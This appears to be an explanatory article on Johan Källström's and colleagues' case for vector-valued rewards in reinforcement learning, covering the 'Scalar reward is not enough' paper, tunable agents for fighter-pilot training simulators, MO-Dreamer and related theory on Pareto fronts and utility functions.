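# Johan Källström's case for vector-valued rewards in safe and aligned agents

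## What does Källström argue, and where?

Johan Källström is a reinforcement learning researcher who completed a doctorate at Linköping University, Sweden, in 2023. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that get more reward. The reward is usually a single number, or scalar, that measures how well the agent did. Källström and various co-authors argue that when a task has several goals, the agent should instead get a vector, a list with one number for each goal. People can then see how the agent trades its goals off against each other, and can change the trade-off if they disagree with it or their needs change.

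Källström's own work applies this idea to simulators for training fighter pilots. The claims about AI safety come from *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a position paper he wrote with eleven others. The paper responds to the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had proposed a year earlier that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and they had a scalar reward in mind. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, natural or artificial. They add that even if it could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's), it would be the wrong way to build one, because of "unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour".

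### How one number hides a trade-off

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward the agent collects over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. It is written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If each reward is a scalar (a single number), any two policies can be ranked by expected return, though they may tie.

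*Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2019) includes a small traffic task in which an agent must trade speed against safety. The agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and has to collect two items in the upper corners. A road with moving cars lies between the items, and the agent can either go the long way round or cut across and risk a collision. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the agent in its most cautious setting took 28.6 steps on average and almost never hit a car. In its most hurried setting, it took 14.2 steps and had 2.14 collisions per run.

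Suppose a designer scores these runs with a single number, subtracting 1 point for each step and 6.73 points for each collision. (Källström and Heintz used other penalties; these are for illustration and ignore discounting.) The cautious policy scores −28.6. The hurried one scores −14.2 − (6.73 × 2.14), which is also −28.6. By this score the two policies are equally good, though one keeps clear of the cars and the other hits them about twice a trip. The designer has decided that a collision is as bad as 6.73 steps of travel time, and someone who sees only the score can't find that out.

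With a vector reward, the two results stay distinct, at (−28.6, 0) for the cautious policy and (−14.2, −2.14) for the hurried one. The formula for the return is the same as before, except that each r is now a list. Each policy is better on one objective and worse on the other, so ranking them requires a utility function, a rule that specifies how a user trades the objectives off by turning a vector of results into one value. The simplest is a linear weighting, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the products. The 6.73 was a weight of this kind. It is now in the utility function instead of the reward, so a user can read it and replace it without changing the record of steps and collisions.

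Some comparisons need no weights. A policy that took 30 steps and had one collision would be worse than the cautious policy on both objectives, so nobody who wants short trips and few collisions would choose it. Researchers say that the cautious policy dominates this one, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, so none of them can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

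Källström and Heintz also ran two settings in between, one with 20.9 steps and 0.44 collisions, the other with 25.3 steps and 0.26 collisions. None of the four results dominates another. Under a linear weighting, the hurried policy comes out best if a collision counts as less than about 3.9 steps, the cautious policy if it counts as more than about 17.5, and the 20.9-step policy anywhere in between. The 25.3-step policy never comes out best, but a user who wants the shortest trip with at most 0.3 collisions per run would pick it. Such a limit is a non-linear utility function, which fixed weights cannot express. The thresholds come from averages in one toy task and don't apply outside it, but the example shows why the choice of utility function matters as well as the choice of weights.

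### From Saab's simulators to a doctorate

Källström came to this subject from flight simulation. A biographical note in a conference paper (Källström, 2019) describes a background in modelling and simulation for flight training systems at Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and doctoral studies at both Saab and Linköping. Saab also coordinated a research project on pilot training from November 2017 to December 2021, with 5 million kronor from Sweden's innovation agency, according to Vinnova's *LVC Simulation for Improved Training Efficiency*. LVC stands for "live, virtual and constructive", meaning that one exercise combines real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-controlled forces. Källström's papers acknowledge funding from the same national aeronautics programme.

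Källström's original reason for keeping rewards separate was a teaching need. Pilot training simulations need believable computer-controlled allies and opponents, but instructors rarely have the AI expertise to build them, and a conventionally trained agent behaves the same way for every trainee. In a doctoral research plan, *Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training* (2020), Källström proposed using several objectives so that an agent's priorities could change during the simulation to suit each trainee.

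Källström and Fredrik Heintz, also of Linköping, wrote the first main paper on the idea, the 2019 paper with the traffic task. It introduced a tunable agent, which takes the user's weights as an input, so the user can change its behaviour without retraining it. Later that year, they applied the work to air combat simulation in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training* (Källström and Heintz, 2019). Two large collaborations followed in 2022, a practical guide to the field in April and the position paper in July.

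In *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions*, Källström and Heintz (2023) presented MO-Dreamer, an agent for cases where the user's trade-offs change while it is learning or in use. In their example, the best way for a mining company to run the same mine with the same machines changes with the prices of ore and fuel. MO-Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model with many different weights on the objectives to prepare for such changes.

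Källström defended his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training*, on 8 December 2023 (Linköping University, 2023). The first half includes a user study on what learning agents need to offer in fighter pilot training. The study found that one of the most important capabilities is adapting behaviour to the phase of training and to the individual trainee. The second half develops MO-Dreamer and the tunable agent, here called T-Actor.

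The most recent of the main papers, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), extends the separation of reward and utility to tasks with a single reward. It describes another mining company, which could gamble on exploratory digging but might then break its delivery contracts. The reward is the amount mined. The utility function subtracts the contract penalty and an unknown sum, h, for damage to the company's reputation. Because h is unknown, the agent learns a policy for each of many values of h, and the managers choose among the policies after seeing what each would do. The paper gives Källström's affiliation as Linköping University but does not mention a post.

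### Who wrote what

"Källström's case" is shorthand for a group's position. Källström is third of twelve authors on the position paper, whose corresponding author is Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia. The paper does not list individual contributions, and nothing shows whether Källström drafted any of the safety argument. The same twelve people signed a three-page summary, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Källström is fourth of eighteen authors on the practical guide, after Conor Hayes and Roxana Rădulescu, who contributed equally, and Eugenio Bargiacchi. Källström is eighth of twelve on the 2024 paper.

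The alignment argument is also older than Källström's part in it. For further reasons why human-aligned AI needs several objectives, the position paper by Vamplew and colleagues cites a 2018 article by Vamplew and four others, published the year before Källström's first papers on the subject. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley later presented the case without Källström in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

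In Källström's individual writing, the 2020 research plan lists "tactical mission goals, resource consumption and safety" among the conflicting objectives of a team of agents in simulated air combat. Safety there is something the team has to weigh during a mission, and is unrelated to keeping an AI system under human control. Källström was also principal investigator of *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Agent-Based Simulation*, a computing project at Linköping University that ran from December 2022 to June 2023. According to its abstract, the advantage of multiple objectives is that they allow the complex non-linear utility functions needed to model human decisions. Neither text discusses alignment, and neither does the abstract of the thesis. "Safety, performance and realism" would be a fair summary of what the training agents have to balance, but the phrase is not Källström's,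 and the 2020 plan treats realism as a requirement on the behaviour models rather than as one of the competing objectives.

### When do the user's preferences become known?

*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) contains the fullest account of the method. It is for researchers who already know ordinary reinforcement learning and practitioners whose problems have several objectives. It leaves the full survey of algorithms to earlier work and concentrates on the decisions a designer has to make. Its main advice is to start from the user's utility, because finding the entire Pareto front by default can take a lot of computation, and much of the front may be of no use to that user.

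A designer who follows them first gathers what is known about the user's preferences and decides what kinds of policy are acceptable. For example, a policy that sometimes acts at random can score higher in theory, but patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. These two steps determine whether the agent should learn one policy or a set, which narrows the choice of algorithm. If it learns a set, the user also needs a way to choose from it.

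One easily overlooked decision is whether the user cares about the average result or about each single run. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones, and the commuter should maximise u(E[R]), the utility u of the expected return R. If every late arrival brings a fine, the commuter should maximise E[u(R)], the expected utility of each day's return. The two lead to the same policy when u is a linear weighting, but can lead to quite different ones when it is non-linear.

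Hayes and colleagues then distinguish six scenarios, largely by when the user's preferences become known. If the preferences are known before learning starts, the agent needs only the one policy that suits them. In other cases they emerge during learning. For example, a traveller who cannot put a number on comfort can rank sample journeys, and the agent infers the preferences from the ranking.

Often the preferences become clear only after learning. In that case the agent needs multi-policy learning, in which it learns a set of policies that suit different trade-offs and somebody chooses one later. The utility function may eventually become explicit, for instance when the weights are market prices that nobody could know earlier, or it may stay implicit in the users' judgment. For example, a local council that has to balance irrigation against flood risk at a reservoir can compare the results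 each policy would produce and pick one without writing down a formula.

Finally, preferences may keep changing. In the dynamic utility scenario, the agent has to adapt to these changes, as in military purchasing, where equipment takes years to build and priorities change with the government. The last scenario is the review-and-adjust cycle, in which people choose a policy, review its results, and then revise the choice, the utility function or the objectives. Hayes and colleagues added these two scenarios and the interactive case of the traveller to three scenarios from a 2013 survey by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley.

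Källström's own agents cover two of these situations. The tunable agent trains on a range of weights, and an instructor sets the weights afterwards. MO-Dreamer is for weights that change while the agent is still learning.

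## Why might a single reward number not be enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) try to explain why animals have so many different abilities and how machines might get them. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the locations. Researchers often study perception, memory and social intelligence as separate problems with separate goals. Silver and colleagues suggest that all of these abilities could arise from pursuing one reward, if the environment is complex enough to require them. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a program that became good at Go's openings, tactics and endgames by learning from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

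This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues some reward. It is easy to confuse with Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be stated as maximising a cumulative scalar reward. Silver and colleagues separate the two in a footnote, but they also write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem.

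Most of the theoretical arguments in the position paper that Källström co-wrote are replies to those two remarks. Even if all of these arguments are correct, an agent with one crude reward might still become intelligent. Vamplew and colleagues agree that knowledge, learning and imitation could develop from a scalar reward.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a designer can combine objectives with fixed weights, but point out that a weighted sum rules out some good compromises. Suppose that policies A, B and C return (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, so none of them dominates another. If the first objective has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B always scores 4. The scores of A and C add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5 and B never scores highest. B lies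 in a concave part of the Pareto front, and maximising a weighted sum never selects such a point.

Suppose the user cares only about whichever objective did worse, so the utility is the smaller of the two numbers. A and C each have a utility of 0, and B has a utility of 4. This user wants B, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum will never choose it.

Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller that had to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found some better policies. The comparison shows that a hand-made scalar reward can leave good policies undiscovered, but not that every possible weighting would have missed them.

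B can lose its advantage, however, if the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and C before each episode (one complete run of the task). The average result is then (5, 5), and its smaller number, 5, beats B's 4. But every episode ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), and is worth 0. The value of the coin toss therefore depends, as it did for the commuter, on whether the average or each single run matters. Hayes and colleagues call the utility of the average result scalarised expected returns (SER), and the average utility of the single results expected scalarised returns (ESR).

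| Policy | Result of an episode | Value under SER | Value under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

Under SER, the argument is much weaker if the agent can mix policies at random. Hayes and colleagues report that randomly mixing the policies that weighted sums can find is enough to build a best policy for any utility function that always counts more of an objective as better. Källström and Heintz's traffic task has the same structure as the A, B, C example. No linear weighting favoured its 25.3-step policy, which suited a user with a limit of 0.3 collisions per run. An agent that used the 20.9-step policy on 68% of its runs and the cautious policy on the rest would average about 23.4 steps and 0.3 collisions, so it would meet the same limit in fewer steps.

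Even then, the weighted sum doesn't pick out the coin toss. With equal weights, A, C and the coin toss all score 5, so an agent that learns from this score has no reason to mix. Somebody has to apply the real utility function to find the right mixture.

Mixing is also unacceptable in many tasks. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam controller that has some chance of opening the gates and emptying the reservoir, with catastrophic results for the nearby town. That risk would be unacceptable even if the controller performed well on average. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) describe a car that drives for speed during half the year and for comfort during the other half. Its yearly averages are excellent, but it never meets the user's minimum for both on the same day.

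So the argument is strongest when each episode matters by itself, or when the agent may not randomise. But a scalar reward can work in the ESR case too. If the user cares about the smaller of the two objectives' totals in each episode, the designer can give the agent that total as its reward when the episode ends. B then yields 4, while A, C and the coin toss yield 0, so an ordinary agent will prefer B. This reward is a scalar, though not a weighted sum, and the designer needs a running total for each objective to calculate it.

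### Can a number express strict priority?

Some people don't want to trade one objective for another at all. They want the first objective to decide and the second only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then by their second. Vamplew and colleagues write that no scalar can represent this lexicographic ordering, citing the economist Gérard Debreu.

No single score can represent strict priority over all pairs of real numbers. Suppose a function f did, so that a pair (x, y) with a larger x always scored higher and y only broke ties. Then f(x, 1) would be greater than f(x, 0) for every x, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because every pair with the larger x would score higher. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every real number x would need its own fraction. There are more real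 numbers than fractions, so f can't exist.

A single reward number can represent strict priority between two objectives when an agent chooses among finitely many policies. Suppose three policies return (3, 0), (2, 100) and (2, 0). With a weight of 101 on the first objective and 1 on the second, they score 303, 302 and 202, which is the order strict priority requires. In general, if the second weight is 1, the first must exceed the largest difference on the second objective divided by the smallest non-zero difference on the first. A designer therefore has to know roughly how large those differences are before choosing the weight.

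A weighted sum can again fail to match strict priority when a policy mixes outcomes at random. A policy that returns (3, 0) once in a hundred episodes and (2, 0) otherwise averages (2.01, 0). Strict priority ranks this above (2, 100), but the weighted sum ranks it below, at 203.01 against 302. A weight above 10,000 would correct the order, but a rarer mixture would need a larger weight. The best policy is still to return (3, 0) every time, so a large weight is enough for a designer who needs only the best policy, but not for one who needs the whole ranking. It is not obvious that many users would want the strict ranking here, since it gives up 100 units of the second objective for a hundredth of a unit of the first.

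### What happens when fuel gets more expensive?

A scalar reward also fixes the trade-off for as long as the agent learns from it. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose designers have balanced travel time, comfort, safety and fuel in one reward. If the price of fuel then rises sharply, the designers have to rewrite the reward and the car has to learn again, because it has only received totals. A car with a vector reward gets a separate figure for fuel. If it has already learned policies for many weightings, its operator can put more weight on fuel and the car can change its driving immediately.

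But the designers could have let the first car observe the price of fuel. If its single reward number counts money spent and the price varies during training, the car can learn to save fuel when fuel is expensive. Silver and colleagues understand generalisation similarly, as adapting to new states within one continuing stream of experience.

That solution covers only the changes that the designers anticipated and the car met in training. A vector reward makes past experience easier to reuse. If the record of a trip lists time and fuel separately, the agent can rescore the trip with any weights. It couldn't do this from a recorded total, because the total can't be split back into its parts. The Conditioned Network, an algorithm that Vamplew and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, uses experience from one weighting to improve its behaviour under others. It is a single neural network that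 takes the weights as an input, as Källström's tunable agent does. An agent can also learn about quantities that have no weight yet, but only if somebody has decided to measure them.

### Which problem is the special case?

Silver and colleagues consider scalar reward the general problem, and prefer to work on it because a solution will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, while turning a vector into a scalar loses information. They add that some guarantees for scalar rewards don't hold for vector rewards. For example, a simple one-shot game with scalar payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, but the game may not have one if payoffs are vectors.

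The mathematical argument for vector rewards is correct, but it settles less than its proponents suggest. An agent that knows its user's preferences still has to apply a utility function to the vector, which gives a single number for each policy. The disagreement is about when to convert the objectives into one number. A scalar reward does this at every step, and the agent adds up the results. With a vector reward, the agent can instead apply the utility function to the totals for each episode (expected scalarised returns, or ESR) or to averages over many episodes (scalarised expected returns, or SER).

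### The conditions for a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a step-by-step scalar reward can express. Their subject is Sutton's hypothesis, not reward-is-enough. They consider a user's preferences over histories (sequences of what the agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories. A scalar reward that depends only on the latest step, known as a Markov reward, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

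- Completeness: the user can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a user who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y stays the same if both are mixed with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor, which depends only on that step.

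The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. These four are enough to guarantee a kind of scalar reward, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change that step makes in the utility of the whole history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need to remember the history.

The A, B, C example breaks a different axiom under each criterion. Under SER, A and C are equally good, so independence requires that a coin toss between them be no better than C. But the user values the coin toss at 5 and C at 0. No scalar reward can reproduce this, even one that depends on the whole history. Under ESR, independence holds but temporal γ-indifference fails, because the value of another point on one objective depends on how many points the agent already has on both. Letting the reward also depend on the running totals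 solves this. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of repair for a risk-averse agent.

Giving the first number strict priority violates continuity, because no probability makes a gamble between (3, 0) and (2, 0) exactly as good as (2, 100). Any chance of (3, 0) makes the gamble better, and with no chance of it the gamble is worse.

For SER, at least, it seems too quick to conclude that preferences like these are irrational and that a designer shouldn't try to express them. If the two numbers are what two people receive, someone might reasonably prefer a coin toss to giving everything to one of them, even though that preference violates independence.

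Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, later proved a stricter result for agents with several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce a complete ranking of policies by their expected returns only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority, maximising the worst objective, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. They also found similar limits for attitudes to risk and for modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the starting point, which concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.

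Skalse and Abate's result depends on requiring the reward to capture the whole ranking of policies. For any single policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward will make it optimal. A designer who already knew that B was the right policy could reward the agent for making B's moves, but finding B is much of the agent's job. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because agents in complex tasks rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

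### Many drives from one criterion

Vamplew and colleagues think evolution has produced something like vector rewards, as we would expect if they are so useful. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different timescales. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can wait hours or days to eat. A region at the front of the brain may put different rewards on a common scale, but their relative weights vary, so food counts for more when an animal is hungry. This variation is only weak evidence against a scalar reward, because a single reward could also depend on how hungry the animal is.

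A bigger difficulty is that, by Vamplew and colleagues' own account, evolution optimises a single criterion, reproductive fitness, and it has produced animals with many drives. Silver and colleagues accordingly treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent with one external reward might also develop internal rewards of its own. They reply that designing separate rewards is more practical than waiting for the agent to restructure itself, but concede that such practical points don't count against a theoretical hypothesis.

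### Separating utility from a single reward

In the 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues keep the utility function but drop the requirement for several objectives. They argue that designers of ordinary agents already make choices that could be left to the user, such as setting the discount factor γ. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can collect either a gold nugget worth 1 or a nugget worth 3 that takes ten steps longer to reach. It will choose the larger one if 3γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.9. Nothing in the environment determines γ, and a user who sees only the finished agent can't tell what another value would have produced. Vamplew and colleagues propose making γ part of the utility function, learning policies for many values in parallel, and letting the user choose among them.

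They treat risk in the same way. A common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 0.05, the agent considers only the worst 5%, and if it is 1, the measure is the ordinary average. A designer normally fixes α before training, but a multi-policy agent could learn a policy for each of many values. Another of their utility functions, −|ω − R|, penalises the agent by how far the return R is from a target ω, whether above or below it.

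A linear utility function only rescales a single reward, so the useful ones are non-linear. These make learning harder because many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. With a non-linear utility function, the value of the next reward can depend on what the agent has already collected, so this split no longer works. Vamplew and colleagues suggest including past rewards in the agent's state. They also warn that reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide learning, may change the best policy when the utility function is non-linear, even under conditions where it would not for an ordinary agent. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it does not show how well such agents would learn.

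Deschamps and colleagues say that most research on multi-objective agents still assumes linear utility. Their 2026 paper is about agents whose users switch between non-linear utility functions, as a commuter who normally puts comfort before speed might do in an emergency. Hayes and colleagues had written that a finite number of policies can cover all the utility functions a user might adopt. Deschamps and colleagues think this is true only of linear functions, because non-linear ones may require the entire Pareto front, which can contain infinitely many results.

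They therefore train a single network of fixed size instead of storing a policy for each utility function. Their method divides the range of possible returns into a grid and averages the utility function over each cell. It then uses these averages to strengthen or weaken connections in the network, so each utility function gets a partly different sub-network. The method outperformed their baselines in standard test environments. But the grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. At ten divisions per objective, it has 100 cells for two objectives and a million for six.

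## What have Källström's own agents shown?

The agents that Källström and Heintz built in 2019 and 2023 combine their objectives with linear weights, so their results can't settle the dispute over compromises that a weighted sum misses. The experiments test whether one agent can learn to follow many different weightings, and how much performance it loses by doing so.

### What did the pilots want?

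Källström, Granlund and Heintz, in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, studied what fighter pilots and their instructors need from computer-controlled aircraft. They interviewed three pilots repeatedly, and 25 filled in a survey. All were experienced and came from the Swedish Air Force and Saab, which employs test pilots. The survey listed statements about how agents should behave. Each pilot scored the importance of every statement from 1 to 10 for each of three phases of training: basic training on a new aircraft, practice of standard tactical procedures, and team training for whole missions.

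Many of the scores depended on the training phase. Challenging opponents had a low median score for basic training and high medians for the two later phases. Pilots explained in the interviews that someone learning to use a new sensor needs opponents on predictable routes, because a clever opponent would be a distraction. In mission training, the same person needs opponents that can find and exploit flaws in a plan. In every phase, the pilots wanted to be able to make an agent behave predictably and to explain afterwards why it had acted that way.

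The survey's statement about realistic performance was that agents should not always carry out their manoeuvres perfectly. Human role-players sometimes make small mistakes on purpose so that trainees can learn to take advantage of them, and the pilots wanted agents to make human-like mistakes too. Rewarding an agent only for winning does not encourage such mistakes. In *Learning Agents for Improved Efficiency and Effectiveness in Simulation-Based Training*, Källström and Heintz therefore aim for agents that suit a trainee's level, rather than the usual goal of superhuman performance.

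The sample was small, and experienced pilots had to answer on behalf of trainees. The survey also covered only which behaviour matters, not how to produce it. An instructor could get varied opponents from a library of separately trained agents, each with its own scalar reward. The study is therefore good evidence that instructors need adjustable agents, but not that the agents need vector rewards.

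A small trial in the same study shows how a reward can omit something users care about. Three simulator engineers took turns flying alongside two agents to intercept intruding aircraft. The agents had learned from a single reward that measured only the distance between each intruder and its nearest defender. The mixed teams succeeded in 80% of their runs, but the agents kept turning where the humans flew straight. Nothing in the reward discouraged rough flying. A designer could add a penalty for it, and if the penalty were a separate objective, an instructor could decide how much it counts.

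### How does the tunable agent learn?

Källström and Heintz built an agent with adjustable priorities in 2019. Normally the environment gives an agent its reward. In their design, the environment instead gives the agent a vector, with a 1 for each kind of event that has just happened and a 0 for each that has not. In the road-crossing task, the events are taking a step, collecting an item, stepping on the road and hitting a car.

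At the start of each training episode, the program draws random weights for the events from ranges the designer has set. A step can subtract between 1 and 10 points, a step on the road up to 20 more, and a collision up to 50 more. An item always adds 50. The weighted sum of the events is the agent's reward for that step.

An agent that steps on to the road and collides with a car loses 1 + 20 + 50 = 71 points under the weights that Källström and Heintz call "always safe", as many as it would lose in 71 ordinary steps. Under the "always fast" weights, it loses 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 points, as many as in three ordinary steps.

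Källström and Heintz use this reward to train a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the return from each possible action. After an action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards r + γ max Q, where r is the reward just received and max Q is the network's estimate for the best next action. They added the current weights to the network's input, alongside the last three images of the grid, so that it can learn to choose different actions in the same position when the weights differ.

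The agent therefore still learns from a scalar, even though the events and the user's weights are separate. It works much like the self-driving car that could observe the price of fuel. Because the agent applies the weights at every step, the method works only with linear utility functions. The agent also stores the weighted reward instead of the events, so it loses one of the main advantages of a vector reward, the ability to rescore old experience with new weights.

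### Can one network replace several?

Källström and Heintz compared the tunable agent with four ordinary agents, each trained with one fixed set of weights. The "fast and safe" and "slow and safe" settings allow the shortcut across the road but penalise collisions heavily.

| Setting | Tunable agent: steps | Tunable agent: collisions | Fixed agent: steps | Fixed agent: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
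| Always safe | 28.6 | 0.00 | 28.3 | 0.00 |
| Always fast | 14.2 | 2.14 | 28.7 | 0.86 |
| Fast and safe | 20.9 | 0.44 | 21.0 | 0.26 |
| Slow and safe | 25.3 | 0.26 | 22.6 | 0.15 |

The experiment's main success was that one network produced both the most cautious and the most hurried behaviour. In the two settings between these extremes, however, it had about 70% more collisions than the agents specialised for them.

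The "slow and safe" result is the weakest. Those weights subtract 1 point for each step and 50 for each collision, so the tunable agent lost an average of 25.3 + (0.26 × 50) = 38.3 points per run, ignoring discounting. The same network's route under the "always safe" weights would have lost only 28.6 points. The network could therefore already produce a better route for the "slow and safe" weights, but it didn't when given them.

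Among the tunable agent's four results, no linear weighting favoured the 25.3-step policy. The fixed agent's policy, with 22.6 steps and 0.15 collisions, dominates it, and a linear weighting can favour that policy, for instance if a collision counts as 20 steps. The 25.3-step policy was therefore probably a result of incomplete learning, rather than evidence of a compromise that linear weights can't reach.

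In the "always fast" setting, the fixed agent did much worse. It often took the long way round despite the large time penalty, and collected an average of only 1.80 of the two items. Källström and Heintz attribute this to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a better one exists. The tunable agent avoided this problem, perhaps because it had practised crossing the road under other weights.

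The tunable agent trained for 20 million steps and each fixed agent for 10 million. A tunable agent trained for only 10 million steps was less reliable, taking 33.8 steps and collecting 1.82 items under the "always safe" weights. Even so, 20 million steps is half the four fixed agents' combined total, and the tunable agent can also use weights between the four settings.

In a second grid task, the user could set how the tunable agent treated another agent. The grid contained eight items, three of them red, and the other agent tried to collect only the red ones. One weight determined how much the tunable agent gained or lost when the other agent collected an item. The tunable agent took an average of 1.43 red items with this weight at −20, and 0.69 with it at +20 and the other weights unchanged. With the weight still at +20, but red items worth nothing to the tunable agent and green and yellow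 ones worth more, it took 0.06. An instructor could use a setting like this to make an opponent more or less competitive.

### From the grid to the flight simulator

Källström and Heintz then tried the method in the software of Saab's training simulators for the Gripen fighter. A simulated pilot had to reach a target beyond an air defence system, and the user could set how much danger to accept in order to save time. The reward vector had three parts:

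- Goal: how much closer the aircraft had come to the target since the last step.
- Time: −0.5 for every step, which lasted one second.
- Safety: 0 outside the air defence system's range of 20 km, and −((20 − d)/10)² inside it, where d is the distance to the system in kilometres.

The safety penalty rises from 0.25 points at 15 km to 1 point at 10 km and 4 points directly above the system, so a pass near the edge is penalized far less than a flight through the middle. A single number, θ, sets the trade-off between time and safety. The goal has a weight of 1, time θ and safety 1 − θ. (The paper prints the last weight as θ − 1, but that would reward the pilot for flying into range.) Lowering θ from 0.95 to 0.75 makes danger count five times as much and time about a fifth less.

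Källström and Heintz trained five tunable agents with different random starting points and compared them with fixed agents. The two kinds of agent performed similarly at θ = 0.95 and θ = 0.85. At 0.75, the most cautious setting they tested, the tunable agents did worse on average because one of the five failed to reach the target. In their plotted example routes, the tunable agent also flew closer to the air defence system than the fixed agents did. Training the tunable agent took 30 million steps, as many as training all three fixed agents, so in this test a single network saved no training for the three settings.

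T-Actor, the tunable agent in Källström's thesis, uses one network to represent a set of policies on the Pareto front. It probably developed from the 2019 agent, since *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training* includes a chapter called "Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation". According to the thesis abstract, T-Actor reduced the number of training steps in experiments with grid tasks and the air combat training system. That would improve on the 2019 simulator test, though the abstract doesn't specify what T-Actor was compared with.

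None of these experiments measured whether trainees learn more from an opponent that an instructor has tuned. According to Vinnova's project page, the researchers discussed results with pilots throughout the project, but difficulties in the air combat domain led them to spend more effort than planned on algorithms and less on evaluations with pilots in the loop.

### How does MO-Dreamer prepare for new preferences?

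The main test of MO-Dreamer, the 2023 agent for weights that change during learning, was a simulated mining task called Minecart. The agent drives a cart to several mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to base to sell them. The objectives are the value of each ore and the cost of fuel. The weights on these objectives are random and add up to 1, and they change after every episode in one version of the test and after every 1,000 episodes in the other.

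MO-Dreamer extends an existing agent, DreamerV2, that learns a world model. The model turns images of the task into a compact description of the situation and predicts how each action would change it. MO-Dreamer predicts a reward for each objective instead of the single reward DreamerV2 predicts. The agent can then practise in imagined sequences of 15 steps, without using the real environment.

Two further networks learn from this practice, and both receive the current weights. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates the expected return on each objective, so its output is also a vector. After an imagined sequence, the program compares the return with the critic's estimate for each objective before applying the weights. For example, a sequence might bring in 2 units more of the first ore than expected and 1 unit less of the second. With a weight of 0.5 on each ore, the result is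 an improvement of 0.5, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat those actions. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the result is a loss of 0.4, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat them.

MO-Dreamer keeps its objectives separate for longer than the 2019 agent does, so it can reuse experience. During the first fifth of training, half of its practice uses imagined utility functions, which are random weights the agent may not have encountered yet. The imagined sequences start from situations the agent has really been in, so an episode that went badly under one set of weights can help the agent prepare for others.

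Källström and Heintz measured performance by regret, the gap between the best possible result for the current weights and the result the agent achieved. For weights w, regret is V*·w − g·w, where V* is the vector of returns from the best policy for those weights, g is the agent's vector of returns, and the dot denotes a weighted sum. Nobody knows the best policy for Minecart, so the researchers used an estimate from a hand-made rule or the best result any of the agents had achieved, whichever was higher.

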